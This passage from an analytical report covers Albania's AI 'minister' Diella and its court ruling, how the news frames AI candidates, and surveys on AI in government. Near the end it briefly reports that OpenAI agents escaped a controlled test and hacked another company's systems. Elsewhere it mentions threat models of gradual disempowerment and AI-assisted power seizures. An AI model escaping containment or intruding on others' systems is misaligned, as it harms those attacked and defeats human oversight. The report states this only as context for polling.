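Opposition politicians asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or contributed to fraud, and whether it would be the programmer. Thirty-nine Democratic Party members took a related complaint to the Constitutional Court, arguing that the president had exceeded his powers by creating a new ministerial structure and that Diella did not meet the constitution's requirements for a minister.

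The court heard the case on May 26, 2026, rejected it by majority on October 8 and published its reasons on November 9. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The court can review general rules, but the decrees addressed one person, Rama, and created no powers or institutions by themselves. The members of parliament also had no standing to dispute the division of powers, because they had not identified any power of their own that the decrees infringed. On the requirements for ministers, the court found that Diella had never joined the cabinet and was a platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently.

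The opposition had said that Diella could not be a minister because it was a program. The court's majority agreed that it was a program, but concluded that the rules for ministers therefore did not apply to it, so Rama's government could go on using the title. Two broadcasters interpreted the outcome in different but defensible ways. Tv Klan's *Gjykata Kushtetuese publikon vendimin e arsyetuar për ministren virtuale "Diella"* (2026) took it to mean that the appointment remains in force, whereas the Bosnian Serb broadcaster ATV, in *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke*, stressed that the court had not confirmed the appointment as constitutional.

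Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They wanted the court to decide the substance of the complaint, according to 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën", Kushtetuesja* (2026). They argued that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions. They also argued that the government could not dismiss its presentation of Diella as a matter of image, because that presentation conflicted with the laws on how the state is organised. The dissent takes the title of minister more seriously than the majority did. This has some merit, because citizens deal with the government as it presents itself to them, and few will read a judgment to learn that Diella is a data-processing tool.

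The majority was clear, though, that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a power that the law gives to an official. Officials are responsible for what they do with the help of AI and may not use the technology as an excuse. An observer quoted by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, had joked that politicians would be able to "blame the bot" for unpopular decisions, but under the ruling they cannot do so in law. The court also called for a clear legal basis, human supervision, protection against algorithmic bias and a way to suspend a system if someone may have tampered with its data.

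Officials may still avoid being held accountable in practice. Suppose Diella ranks twenty bids, a commission approves the ranking, and it later emerges that someone at another agency had altered the data. The commission's members are responsible for the award, but they could not have seen the alteration, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that they meant to do wrong. The person who changed the data never signed anything. Naming a responsible official settles who must explain the decision, but that official also needs enough time and information to disagree with the software. Rama's promise to make every step auditable would help if his government keeps it.

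### From a machine in power to a façade

The objections to Diella shifted over the year. In September and October 2025, many concerned a machine taking on a minister's work. Kosovo 2.0's *Diella* (2025) reported strong concern about how the system would function. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* described Diella as different from the failed AI candidates because it would probably help decide which bids won.

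Battista and Rivas-de-Roca focused on accountability, complaining that citizens had no clear way to monitor Diella's decisions. Like Vuković, they doubted that software is neutral, and they added that its reputation for neutrality could make its makers' biases look legitimate. This concern seems more useful than fear of a rebellious minister, since it would apply even if Diella worked exactly as intended.

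After the December house arrests, critics increasingly described Diella as a display that hid human corruption. *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (Sula, 2026) called it a smokescreen for a scheme to embezzle funds. Gazment Bardhi, who leads the Democratic Party's members of parliament, told El País that Diella was "pure propaganda" and that no algorithm could fix a corrupt government. By then, prosecutors had also accused the deputy prime minister, Belinda Balluku, of violating equality in public tenders. At protests in January, the engineer Azmer Duleviç carried a sign about a fish rotting from the head.

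Critics were suspicious of Diella before the arrests. Bardhi called it a façade for theft on the day of the video speech, and Global Finance's *AI Minister Albania* reported early warnings that the government could manipulate the avatar or use it as a distraction. The arrests gave this suspicion much better evidence, but they did not prove Sula's version of it, since a government can sincerely want a tool against corruption while some of its officials are corrupt. Bojan Perkov of the SHARE Foundation, a digital-rights group, told OCCRP, more modestly, that spectacular AI announcements often serve more as propaganda than as reform.

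The complaint that a machine is governing is hard to reconcile with the complaint that it is for show, since Diella would need power for the first to be true and no power for the second. Jorida Tabaku, a Democratic member of parliament, avoided this conflict by warning that, under a system without integrity, AI could become a black box that concentrates power instead of exposing abuse. She fears that people in office will use AI to escape scrutiny, a related but much milder danger than the power seizures that Davidson and colleagues describe.

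Nearly all of these comments come from politicians, activists, journalists and experts, and the politicians had an obvious interest in attacking Rama. The comments don't show what most Albanians feared, but they do suggest that people close to the case came to worry less about the AI than about who controlled it. Bisha sued the government, saying that she had licensed her face and voice for an assistant, not a minister, and that she had been harassed since the assistant's promotion. The government denies misusing her likeness.

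### The procurement reform of November 2026

The government presented its next step in November 2026, with another video of Diella. Under the new model, a specialised body called the Central Purchasing Operator runs tenders for ministries, and AI is to help at every stage. The government's account, MIA's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar, më shumë transparencë, siguri* (2026), says that humans will still make the decisions.

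Rama defended the wider record by saying that contracts awarded by direct negotiation without prior notice had fallen from 31 percent of procedures in 2012 to 2.4 percent in the previous year. He also said that only 23 percent of Albanian contracts had attracted a single bid in 2025, compared with 32.3 percent in the European Union. If the figures are right, they support the ordinary reforms that came before the AI system, but they are not evidence for Diella. They also don't rule out rigging, because a tender with three bidders can still have a winner chosen in advance.

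Some of the planned uses look harmless. Businesses would no longer have to collect certificates from different offices, because Diella would draw on more than 40 public registers to keep a virtual file on each company. Others would matter much more. Rama said Diella would supervise the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of price limits and the evaluation of bids.

Someone can fix a tender at these stages, before the commission votes, by writing a specification that only one company can meet. That company then gets the contract, whoever signs it. According to Vox News' *Emirton Suli's testimony in SPAK* (2026), an official told prosecutors that the criteria for AKSHI tenders had been set in advance, and that the working group received the documents from an email address meant to conceal who had written them.

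If the government builds the system as Rama described it, Diella could gain delegated authority without a change in its title or the law. The commission would still sign each award, but it would be choosing among bids that software had scored against criteria that software had helped write. This would be much closer to the gradual handover that Kulveit and colleagues describe than anything that happened in Diella's first year as minister. It would also give the people who configure and maintain the software great influence, so Albanians would have good reason to ask who they are before the first tender goes through it.

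## How the news frames AI candidates and AI rule

Hardly anyone has met an AI candidate or dealt with an AI official, so most people know them only from the news. In most studies that counted news articles about AI in general, alarmed articles were a minority, although danger became a more common theme after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Nobody seems to have published such a count for AI candidates or officials. Individual reports about them suggest that a more common problem than exaggerated danger is a headline that credits software with something people did.

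### How alarmed the coverage is

The most careful hand count of AI news frames covers the two years before ChatGPT. For *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) chose one quality newspaper and one tabloid each from the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. Eleven trained coders went through 2,594 articles and kept the 1,588 that interpreted AI rather than just mentioning it. Progress was the most common frame, at 35.5 percent, and usually presented AI favourably, as a practical help. Uncertainty about how well the technology works followed at 16 percent, and ethics came last of the six frames.

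Zai and colleagues then had software sort the same articles by topic and sentiment. Progress still ranked first, but this time mostly with unfavourable positions. They attribute this to the fact that the software handles context poorly. An article about AI that finds tumours, for instance, may contain many grim words and still be good news. The human readers' judgments are more trustworthy here, and the disagreement is a reason to be cautious about any automated count of how negative the news is.

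For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles from the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. The articles came from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and The Times of India. The researchers used a program to label the kinds of situation that each sentence about AI described, such as a warning or someone being at risk, and checked their main count by hand. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent after the launch.

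That figure includes articles in which AI protects people from a danger, so two readers also judged 400 of the danger-related sentences. They saw AI as the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before the launch (35 percent for one reader and 31 for the other) and about two-thirds of those from after it (64 and 67.5 percent). Much of the increase came from sentences about specific abuses such as fraud, but those about broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled.

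The volume of AI coverage grew far more than the share of it that touched on danger. The sites went from an average of 132 articles on AI a month to 842, which implies that articles touching on danger rose from about 50 a month to about 377. A regular reader could easily have concluded that the press had turned against AI, even though most articles still had no danger-related language in their sentences about it. Ryazanov and colleagues found the articles through Google, which may favour newer ones, so the real growth may have been smaller.

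Two German studies differ on what followed. *German News Coverage of Communicative AI* (Bruns, 2026) reports on a conference talk by Matthias Kast and Martin Bürger, who studied about 3,800 articles from 13 German newspapers between November 2022 and July 2024. People coded 460 of the articles, and a language model extended the coding to the rest. Most articles leaned towards either risk or progress, few weighed both, and progress did not dominate overall.

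Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues, in *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, took a calmer view of six German quality newspapers and magazines. They coded 818 images, with their captions and headlines, from 2019 and from the year after ChatGPT's launch. In the later period, 22 percent of the images were framed around AI's opportunities, 21 percent around its risks, and 10 percent around both equally. The researchers regard this as nuanced reporting, whereas the coverage in Kast and Bürger's study appeared rather unbalanced. Both can be right, because a press can be balanced as a whole while most of its articles take a side, though that overall balance does little for someone who reads one article a week.

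Tone also varies by region. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East from January 2022 to September 2024. They used two language models to extract the moral and the sentiment of 8,924 articles about AI and 4,000 on other subjects. The North American articles about AI focused more on scepticism, risk and greed than those from elsewhere. By their estimate, 33.1 percent of them were negative, compared with 12.8 to 14.7 percent in the other regions. But in all four regions, coverage of AI was less negative than coverage of other subjects, and in North America 40.8 percent of the articles on other subjects were negative.

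Piper and Pearman conclude that North American caution about AI mostly reflects a general habit of negative reporting. When they accounted for each article's sentiment, the regional gap in cautionary morals shrank from 15.1 to 5 percentage points. This calculation is less persuasive than the comparison with other news, because an article may be negative because its writer is worried about AI. English-language outlets in China write largely for foreigners, so their coverage may differ from what most Chinese readers see.

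Counting positive and negative articles can miss slant in what the articles assume. João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage in The New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo between June 2020 and September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found fascination with AI but also a recurring assumption that its impact is unavoidable, even if nobody knows what course it will take. Magalhães argues that this framing served big technology companies' interests, and that journalists should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance.

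His criticism matters especially for AI rule, because readers who assume AI will run public services may argue only about how to live with it, never about whether to allow it. The gradual handover that Kulveit and colleagues describe would be easier if people thought objecting was pointless.

### Who gets to speak

Journalists supplied 62.6 percent of the frames that Zai and colleagues coded by hand. Economic actors, such as companies, supplied 13.4 percent, scientists 11.5 percent and politicians only 3.2 percent. Politicians came first in the software's count, at 32.8 percent, because it included any named person who was the subject of a sentence, whether or not the article gave their view of AI. So before ChatGPT, newspaper readers rarely heard about AI from the politicians who would decide whether a ministry uses it.

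The framing of AI also varies with the speaker. Kast and Bürger found that industry was strongly linked to progress, while politicians and scientists appeared more often alongside risk. Ryazanov and colleagues found that the label for warnings grew more than any other danger label, to about three times its earlier share. A growing part of the worrying news about AI therefore consists of reports that somebody has warned about it. Such a report can be accurate without helping readers judge the danger, so their response depends largely on whether they trust the speaker.

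*AI hype in journalism* describes how reporters writing about automation used to quote government officials and administrators, but turned to technology executives once "AI" became the dominant label. This is unfortunate for coverage of AI in government, because officials choose the software and have to answer for it. An executive can explain what a product does but not why a welfare office relied on it.

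*Framing Generative AI* (2026), a content analysis of The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal, finds that articles attributed responsibility at the level of society more often than to individuals. That is probably better than holding individual users responsible, but it doesn't specify which office or company should act.

### Software that acts, and software that thinks

Critics often complain that journalists write about AI as though it had a mind. Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026), in *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, measured how common this is. They studied 18,032 articles published between 2022 and 2024 by 15 outlets in Europe, Asia, North America and the Middle East. They used software to find 1,631 articles mainly about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and 2,188 sentences in which such a model was the grammatical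 subject. They then coded those sentences by hand.

Nguyen and Wischnewski found that 45.5 percent of the articles about language models presented the model as an agent, something that acts. Only 8.8 percent explicitly described it as having a mind, for example with a verb like "thinks", and none attributed feelings to it. The use of mental language varied between outlets but not between regions. Some of it was hostile, as when a writer called chatbots "bullshitters", so not all such language is free advertising for the companies. However, only 6.19 percent of the sentences denied that the model had agency.

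The popular news sites show a similar pattern. Ryazanov and colleagues found that the share of sentences portraying AI as thinking or speaking fell from 3.22 to 2.33 percent after ChatGPT's launch, although their number rose from 190 to 1,011. As with danger, readers saw more of these portrayals because there was much more news about AI.

In news about AI candidates, describing the AI as acting matters more than describing it as thinking, because a reader can believe that AI Steve stood for Parliament without believing that it thinks.

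It is less clear whether the wording changes anyone's opinion. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 815 people realistic passages about AI, with or without human-like language, and found no substantial difference in how they saw AI afterward. A passage explicitly about AI's dangers did shift people's views, so the experiment could detect a change. This counts against the idea that wording alone makes the public afraid of AI.

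Wording may still affect whom people blame. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the research, cites an experiment by Petersen and Almor in which describing an AI system as an agent or as an instrument influenced how people divided responsibility for harm between the system and its creators. A headline about an AI minister's decision may make it less obvious that the prime minister should answer for the decision, even if the headline leaves readers no more afraid of AI.

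### From AI news to AI officials

These studies offer little direct evidence about how the news covers AI candidates. Battista and Rivas-de-Roca's essay on Diella is about accountability and does not measure coverage. The general corpora end in 2024 or earlier, before Albania appointed Diella and Gaitana ran in Colombia. Some cover the period when AI Steve and VIC ran, but a few stories about minor candidates would be hard to detect among thousands of articles about chatbots, shares and homework.

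The categories are also too broad. Ryazanov and colleagues' danger category includes fraud, cheating and harm to mental health. Zai and colleagues came closer with their "boon and bane" frame, whose negative side covers loss of control and AI taking power from humans. But that side groups a machine takeover with any other apocalyptic account of AI, and it has no separate category for a chatbot with a human candidate behind it.

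Among the 15 most common industries in Piper and Pearman's North American articles, politics had the most negative coverage, while healthcare and finance were covered more favorably. Coverage of an AI minister might therefore be harsher than coverage of an AI doctor. But much of the political news about AI in those years probably concerned faked videos and disinformation, and hostility to those is weak evidence of how a newspaper would treat an AI official.

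For now, the only way to study this coverage is to read individual reports and compare them with what happened. This can show how errors arise, but not how common they are.

### Three stories compared with the facts

In September 2026 the website of the Ukrainian television channel 2+2 published *10 000 розмов одночасно* ("10,000 conversations at once") (Нестеренко, 2026). The headline on the page describes AI, fairly enough, as having tried to become a politician in Britain. The headline for social media sharing is much stronger. It labels the avatar AI Steve a "deputy", meaning a member of parliament, and advertises an explanation of how it "broke" the British election, using a verb that can also mean "hacked".

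Endacott won 179 votes in one constituency, and AI Steve never became a member of parliament. The article leaves out this result, so a reader cannot tell whether it describes a technological breakthrough or a failed campaign. It also calls the campaign the first appearance of AI in politics, although Matsuda had run in Tama six years earlier. The figure of 10,000 conversations is how many the system could supposedly hold at once, not a count of conversations that took place.

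The article's most serious claim is that AI Steve analysed voters' fears and told each of them what they wanted to hear. That would be dangerous, but the author, Yevheniia Nesterenko, gives no example of two voters hearing different promises. She then asks how the same algorithms manipulate teenagers and directs readers to a new episode of the channel's programme on the subject. The claim about manipulating voters introduces that episode much better than the fact that AI Steve, a British candidate, lost badly would have.

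The second story is the claim that Diella took bribes. Near the end of *Напоминает фантастическое существо* ("Resembles a fantastical creature"), an article about Gaitana, the Ukrainian magazine Focus mentions in passing that another outlet, Newsbar, had reported in December 2025 that the world's first AI minister had been caught with bribes. Focus does not say there whether Newsbar was reporting an investigation, a rumour or a joke.

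The claim is false. Prosecutors placed AKSHI's director under house arrest in December, so somebody may have turned an inquiry into officials into a story about their chatbot. The false version hides the people who could actually take a bribe. It probably spread because it made a neat joke about Rama's promise of an incorruptible minister, and because journalists seldom check the background paragraph at the end of an article as carefully as its main subject.

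The rest of the Focus article is more careful than its last lines. It credits the Colombian newspaper El Colombiano, explains that real people were behind the image, and notes that citizens would occupy any seat Gaitana won. It also reports that the 10,000 people registered on the platform had to confirm their identity, which partly answers the worry about one person casting many votes.

Gaitana is the third example. The project's co-founder Natalia Aase complained to The Bogotá Post that many local outlets had reported that an AI was going to Congress, when humans were leading the project. She was right about the law and the plan. Yet the same article opens with an AI candidate on the ballot and later introduces Carlos Redondo and Luz Rincón as "the two humans represented by Gaitana". That reverses their legal roles, since the humans were the candidates and the software had no legal standing.

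The campaign is partly to blame when reporters write about the avatar, because it gave the software a name, a face and a voice and sent it to give interviews. Focus quotes the avatar as telling an interviewer that it was there to give the community back the right to make decisions. Rama and Miller are also partly to blame for how their software was covered, since both gained attention by featuring it prominently.

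### Curious, proud and sceptical reports

Many other reports about Diella were neither alarmed nor false. When Rama announced the appointment, AP (2025) made the prime minister the subject of its headline and put "minister" in quotation marks. Global Finance took a curious and partly favourable tone, saying that the promise of an incorruptible, nonpartisan watchdog might appeal. It also quoted Diella's statement that it had come to help people, not replace them.

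Albanian television could treat foreign attention to Diella as an achievement. Scan TV's *Diella, the first minister created by AI* collected reactions from abroad, including Politico's, and described Diella as a virtual official who would take an active part in governing, which went well beyond anything the software had done. Foreign reporters repeated the government's claim, and an Albanian broadcaster could then present their interest as evidence that the claim was important.

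The Lowy Institute suggests that this pride was stronger among Albanians abroad. Many of them saw Diella as a symbol of a modern and confident country, while people in rural areas with poor internet access found the experiment remote from their lives. The institute also cites The Loop, the blog that published Vuković's article, for the term "avatar democracy", which describes a simulation in which accountability becomes a performance.

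By mid-October 2025, some coverage had become sceptical. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) opens with a playful list of what the minister lacks, such as a body and a passport, but its introduction notes that many questions remained unanswered after the initial hype. The headline also names Rama as the person who wanted the public's trust, which makes the politics clearer than the avatar's whole speech did.

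### The missing operator

AP's coverage shows how easily a headline can omit the people behind an AI system. *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025), which AP published a week after the announcement, covered Diella's first appearance in parliament. In Fortune's headline, Diella addresses parliament and comments on the constitution, but the government had played a video of a scripted speech. "Government plays video of its chatbot to parliament" would have been accurate and would have made clear that the opinion of the constitution was the government's.

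AP's earlier headline put Rama first because he made the appointment, and its headline about the speech put Diella first because the speaker on screen was an avatar. This difference is no reason to suspect AP of promoting Diella. But promoters can take advantage of this way of writing headlines by staging events in which software plays the part that a person usually plays.

The same thing happened when the actress Anila Bisha sued the government over the use of her face and voice. Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, names Bisha in the first lines and explains her complaint, but the headline gives the impression that Diella was on trial. In fact, a person was holding other people responsible for a piece of software, which is almost the opposite of what someone who read only the headline would have learned.

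*Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings*, a media commentary, criticizes an NBC News headline about Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. After Grok produced antisemitic posts, NBC reported that the chatbot had apologized. The commentary objects that xAI had posted the statement, and that the headline spared Musk questions about the company's engineering and safety. It calls the framing journalistic malpractice. That is harsh for what may have been a convenient shortcut, but the headline would still shift responsibility from the company to the chatbot.

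Giving every headline a human subject would only partly solve the problem. "Rama appoints AI minister" has a human subject but leaves out whether the minister decides anything. Reporters need more time to find that out than to describe an avatar, and Albanian officials might not have had an answer during Diella's first months.

### The appeal of "world's first"

Headlines and opening paragraphs about AI in office often announce a first. Coverage has called Diella the world's first AI minister and Gaitana the first AI candidate on a Colombian ballot, and the South Korean reporter Choi saw Gaitana as the first official recognition of an AI steering a legislator's vote. Some of these claims are true if read narrowly. Albania, for example, seems to have been the first country to give an AI the title of minister.

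A "first" is useful to journalists because they can report it on the day it is announced, before anyone knows whether the thing works. It also implies that more will follow, which makes a small local event seem like the start of a worldwide change. By the time anyone can check the results, the event is no longer new. Diella's appointment was a simpler story for a foreign newspaper than the slow writing of its technical specifications.

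Albania had drawn this kind of coverage before. NE Global's *Fourth estate's useful idiots* criticises an international report on Rama's plan for the "first cashless society". Its writer had told the reporter that the plan was a stunt to distract from serious problems. The report quoted him and included sober analysis by people in finance, but he thought it lacked context and made Rama look like a visionary held back by petty critics. He is plainly hostile to Rama, so his account needs some caution. It is still useful because it describes a report that included critics but, in his view, misled readers by focusing on what was new.

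### Plots and pictures from fiction

Journalists and readers already know stories about thinking machines, which are much older than AI candidates. In 2019 Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal examined fictional and non-fictional texts about such machines and sorted the hopes and fears in them into four pairs. People hope that AI will let them live longer, but fear losing their humanity in the process. They hope for a life of ease, but fear becoming obsolete. They hope that AI will gratify their desires, but fear growing alienated from one another. They hope for dominance over others, but fear that the machines will rise up against them.

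The fear of an uprising suits the news well because an uprising has a villain and a dramatic event. An AI minister also brings this plot to mind most readily, although Diella has never had any power it could use to seize more. The fear of obsolescence is much closer to gradual disempowerment, but a slow handover gives journalists no obvious day to publish the story. Fiction may therefore draw attention to the less likely danger for practical reasons, even when no journalist means to frighten anyone.

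Some researchers who study the news have also used this vocabulary. Zai and colleagues point out that earlier studies named their frames after Pandora's box and Frankenstein's monster, and chose the plainer "boon and bane" themselves to demystify AI. Journalists also compare AI to real catastrophes. Magalhães and Smit found references to nuclear weapons or climate impacts in all three newspapers they studied. Such a comparison can be a serious argument about international control, but in a short article it mainly conveys how worried readers should be.

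Fictional imagery dominates news pictures of AI less than critics assume, at least in German quality papers. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues found that in the year after ChatGPT's launch, people made up 45 percent of the objects pictured. Robots, nearly all of them humanoid, made up 7 percent, down from 16 percent in 2019. The trend may not hold elsewhere. The researchers also cite an automated study of articles from the website AI Topics, in which robots were the most common type of image and became more frequent between 2015 and 2019.

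AI candidates and officials differ from other AI systems in the news because their promoters supply the picture. A silver robot is a poor illustration for an article about a language model, but a picture of Diella in Albanian folk dress accurately shows what the government made, even though it suggests that a woman holds the post. Gaitana's designers gave it a face that reminded Focus of a creature from a cult film, and the magazine put the resemblance in its headline. To leave out these fictional characters, an editor would have had to photograph the people who run the software.

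## What people tell surveys about AI in government

In several international surveys, between a quarter and just over half of respondents favoured giving AI some of politicians' work, or thought it might do that work better. In recent British and American polls, most people said they worried that AI would threaten humanity or escape human control. The pollsters asked quite different questions of different groups of people, so these results don't necessarily contradict each other.

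### Seats in parliament for an algorithm

IE University in Spain ran two of the surveys that suggest some people would accept AI in government. In January 2019 its Center for the Governance of Change polled 2,500 adults in Britain, Spain, Germany, France, Ireland, Italy and the Netherlands. A quarter of them preferred AI to politicians, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* The article describes AI as making policy decisions in one sentence and guiding them in another, and the difference matters because a minister can ignore guidance. However, 70 percent of respondents also said unchecked innovation could do society more harm than good.

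In May 2021 the centre published a second survey, which asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about a more specific proposal, to replace some human members of parliament with an AI that would have access to people's data. Across Europe, 51 percent were in favour, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Washington. Support was highest in Spain (66 percent), Italy (59) and Estonia (56), while 69 percent of Britons, 56 percent of Dutch respondents and 54 percent of Germans were against. Outside Europe, 75 percent of Chinese respondents liked the idea and 60 percent of Americans did not. Over 60 percent of Europeans aged 25 to 34 approved, whereas most people over 55 did not.

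The European majority is too small to mean much. If the centre questioned about the same number of people in each country, it had roughly 250 from each, which gives a margin of error of about six percentage points. That leaves little doubt about Spain or Britain, but the German result could easily have gone the other way. The British figures for and against also add up to 100 percent, so people without an opinion either had to pick a side or were left out. There were probably many such people, since few respondents can have thought about the proposal before. The surveys also don't show that support doubled between 2019 and 2021, because the centre had changed both the question and the list of countries.

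In 2021, a third of Europeans also said they would rather have an algorithm than a civil servant decide on their welfare payments or a visa to work abroad, according to IE University's press release *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*. This answer has more practical importance because agencies can already automate such decisions, as Australia did with Robodebt, without changing a constitution.

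### From fewer members of parliament to no government

In the title of that press release, the university's press office misreported the survey as showing that Europeans wanted robots instead of MPs. Respondents had answered a question about a parliament with fewer human members and some artificial ones. One supporter may have pictured a few dozen AI members whom the humans could outvote. Because the question combined two proposals and allowed one answer, another may only have wanted fewer politicians. CNBC's reporter was more careful, and wrote that most Europeans would like to see "some of their members of parliament" replaced.

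The Next Web's *Majority of Europeans would replace government with AI* (2021) enlarged the proposal again, from MPs to the whole government. The article quotes the survey question correctly further down, so a patient reader could catch the error. But it also describes all 2,769 respondents as Europeans, even though it reports Chinese and American answers a few lines later. The writer thought an AI parliament was a terrible idea, so enthusiasm for AI does not explain the exaggeration. It is easier to criticize a majority for wanting to abolish human government than for being open to a few artificial MPs.

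### Chatbots, doctors and representatives

The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* shows more recent signs of willingness. It found that 58 percent of respondents trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Chatbots also ranked above civil servants, companies and faith leaders in trust, and below only family doctors and public research institutions. The project, which gathers public views on AI for policymakers and developers, surveyed more than 6,000 people in 70 countries over seven rounds.

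Trust in chatbots does not show that people want to be governed by them, any more than the high rank of family doctors shows a wish for government by doctors. Chatbots also have an advantage over members of parliament because they answer politely at any hour and do not make unpopular decisions such as raising taxes. While 55 percent trusted chatbots, only about 34 percent trusted AI companies, which would have to supply an AI minister.

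*A global snapshot of trust and AI*, by the Collective Intelligence Project, claims in a heading that people trust chatbots more than their representatives, but the text below it is about competence, specifically whether AI could make better decisions on people's behalf. The share who thought so rose slightly over three survey rounds between March and August 2025. In the ninth round, held in 2026, 36.6 percent agreed, a substantial minority but well short of 58 percent.

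Far fewer wanted AI to act on this supposed ability. When the project asked how people would like their communities to make decisions, 3.7 percent chose to have an AI decide for them, and 8.4 percent chose to have another person decide. Another 49.7 percent wanted to decide themselves, with an AI helping them understand the issues. Even when asked to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8 percent of participants said it should never set the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6 percent said it should never set a criminal sentence.

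In its 2025 index, the project calls each round's participants a representative sample of the globe. In 2026 it said its survey was not a nationally representative poll, which is the safer description. The ninth round had 1,103 participants from 69 countries, an average of 16 per country. They were recruited through Prolific, a website for online studies, and 67 percent were under 35. Such people probably use chatbots more than their neighbours. If the earlier rounds recruited in the same way, the 58 percent figure may be too high for the world as a whole.

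### British doubts

Surveys in Britain have found more reluctance. The TrustTracker research team asked people there and in Japan about members of parliament using AI. The Conservative MP Tom Tugendhat had criticised colleagues for letting ChatGPT draft their speeches. In *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?*, the team reports that people were open to MPs using AI as a tool but deeply resistant to handing democratic decisions to machines.

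*Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) reports on a survey of more than 2,000 British adults for the innovation charity Nesta. In the survey, 41 percent believed AI is dangerous and should not have a place in the public sector, while 29 percent wanted wide adoption. The first position combines two claims, so someone who thinks AI is dangerous but useful under supervision had no good way to respond to it. Only 40 percent trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly. Comfort with its use was low in every area, from 38 percent for the health service to 28 percent for policing and defence.

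People were far more favourable about a particular product. Nesta held workshops on Magic Notes, a tool that writes up social workers' meetings, and afterwards 74 percent of participants thought its benefits outweighed its risks. Horton contrasts this with the 13 percent who were satisfied with social care at the start, but that figure measures opinion of the service, not the tool. The workshops suggest that people who have learned about an AI tool can accept it, but they don't show how many changed their minds. Someone who approves of a note-taking tool may still object to software that decides who receives care.

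Britons are also uneasy about AI more generally. In a YouGov poll of December 2025, 75 percent were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, and only 8 percent said they would trust it with every task. King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people in April and found that 41 percent were afraid of AI and 24 percent thought it was positive for humanity. People find it much easier to tell a pollster they are concerned than afraid, which probably explains part of the difference between 75 and 41 percent.

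### How many Americans fear losing control

American pollsters asked about AI repeatedly in the autumn of 2026. That summer, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. In September, a researcher at Anthropic, another leading developer, resigned publicly over the danger to humanity. Between a third and three-quarters of Americans told pollsters they had some fear for human survival, depending on how the question was worded.

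The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the highest figure, with 73 percent very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. Because the question said "could potentially", people could say they were concerned without thinking the threat likely, and nearly half of those concerned were only somewhat concerned. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 62 percent of registered voters thought AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports the lowest figure, from a poll for ABC News and The Washington Post in which 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction. In March 2026, before the incidents, YouGov asked about "a technology"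 ending the human race, without naming AI, and 41 percent were concerned.

A poll for Politico helps reconcile these numbers because respondents could choose among several degrees of danger. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that, of 2,064 adults, 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. The first two groups make up 37 percent, close to the one-third of respondents in the ABC poll who saw a high risk. All three make up 63 percent, close to the Reuters/Ipsos figure. So perhaps a third of Americans consider extinction a serious prospect, and roughly another quarter think it possible.

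Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reaches that majority only by counting the 26 percent who chose a moderate risk. The poll asked people to estimate a danger, not to describe their feelings, and many people think there is a moderate risk of nuclear war without being terrified of it. The headline of The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* exaggerates less. It mentions preventing "disaster", whereas Reuters/Ipsos had asked about serious harm to society.

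Most people want humans to stay in control of AI, whatever they think of extinction. In an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports another poll in which more people worried about human misuse than about autonomous AI. These answers don't show how many people were thinking of politics, because human misuse includes fraud and terrorist attacks as well as the kind of coup that Davidson and colleagues describe.

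Another question in the ABC poll comes closer to gradual disempowerment. Sixty-two percent of respondents, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI. That is almost twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction. Respondents may have been thinking more of homework and shopping than of government. Still, this gradual loss seems to worry more Americans than extinction does, even though newspapers find it harder to report.

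### Before and after the summer of 2026

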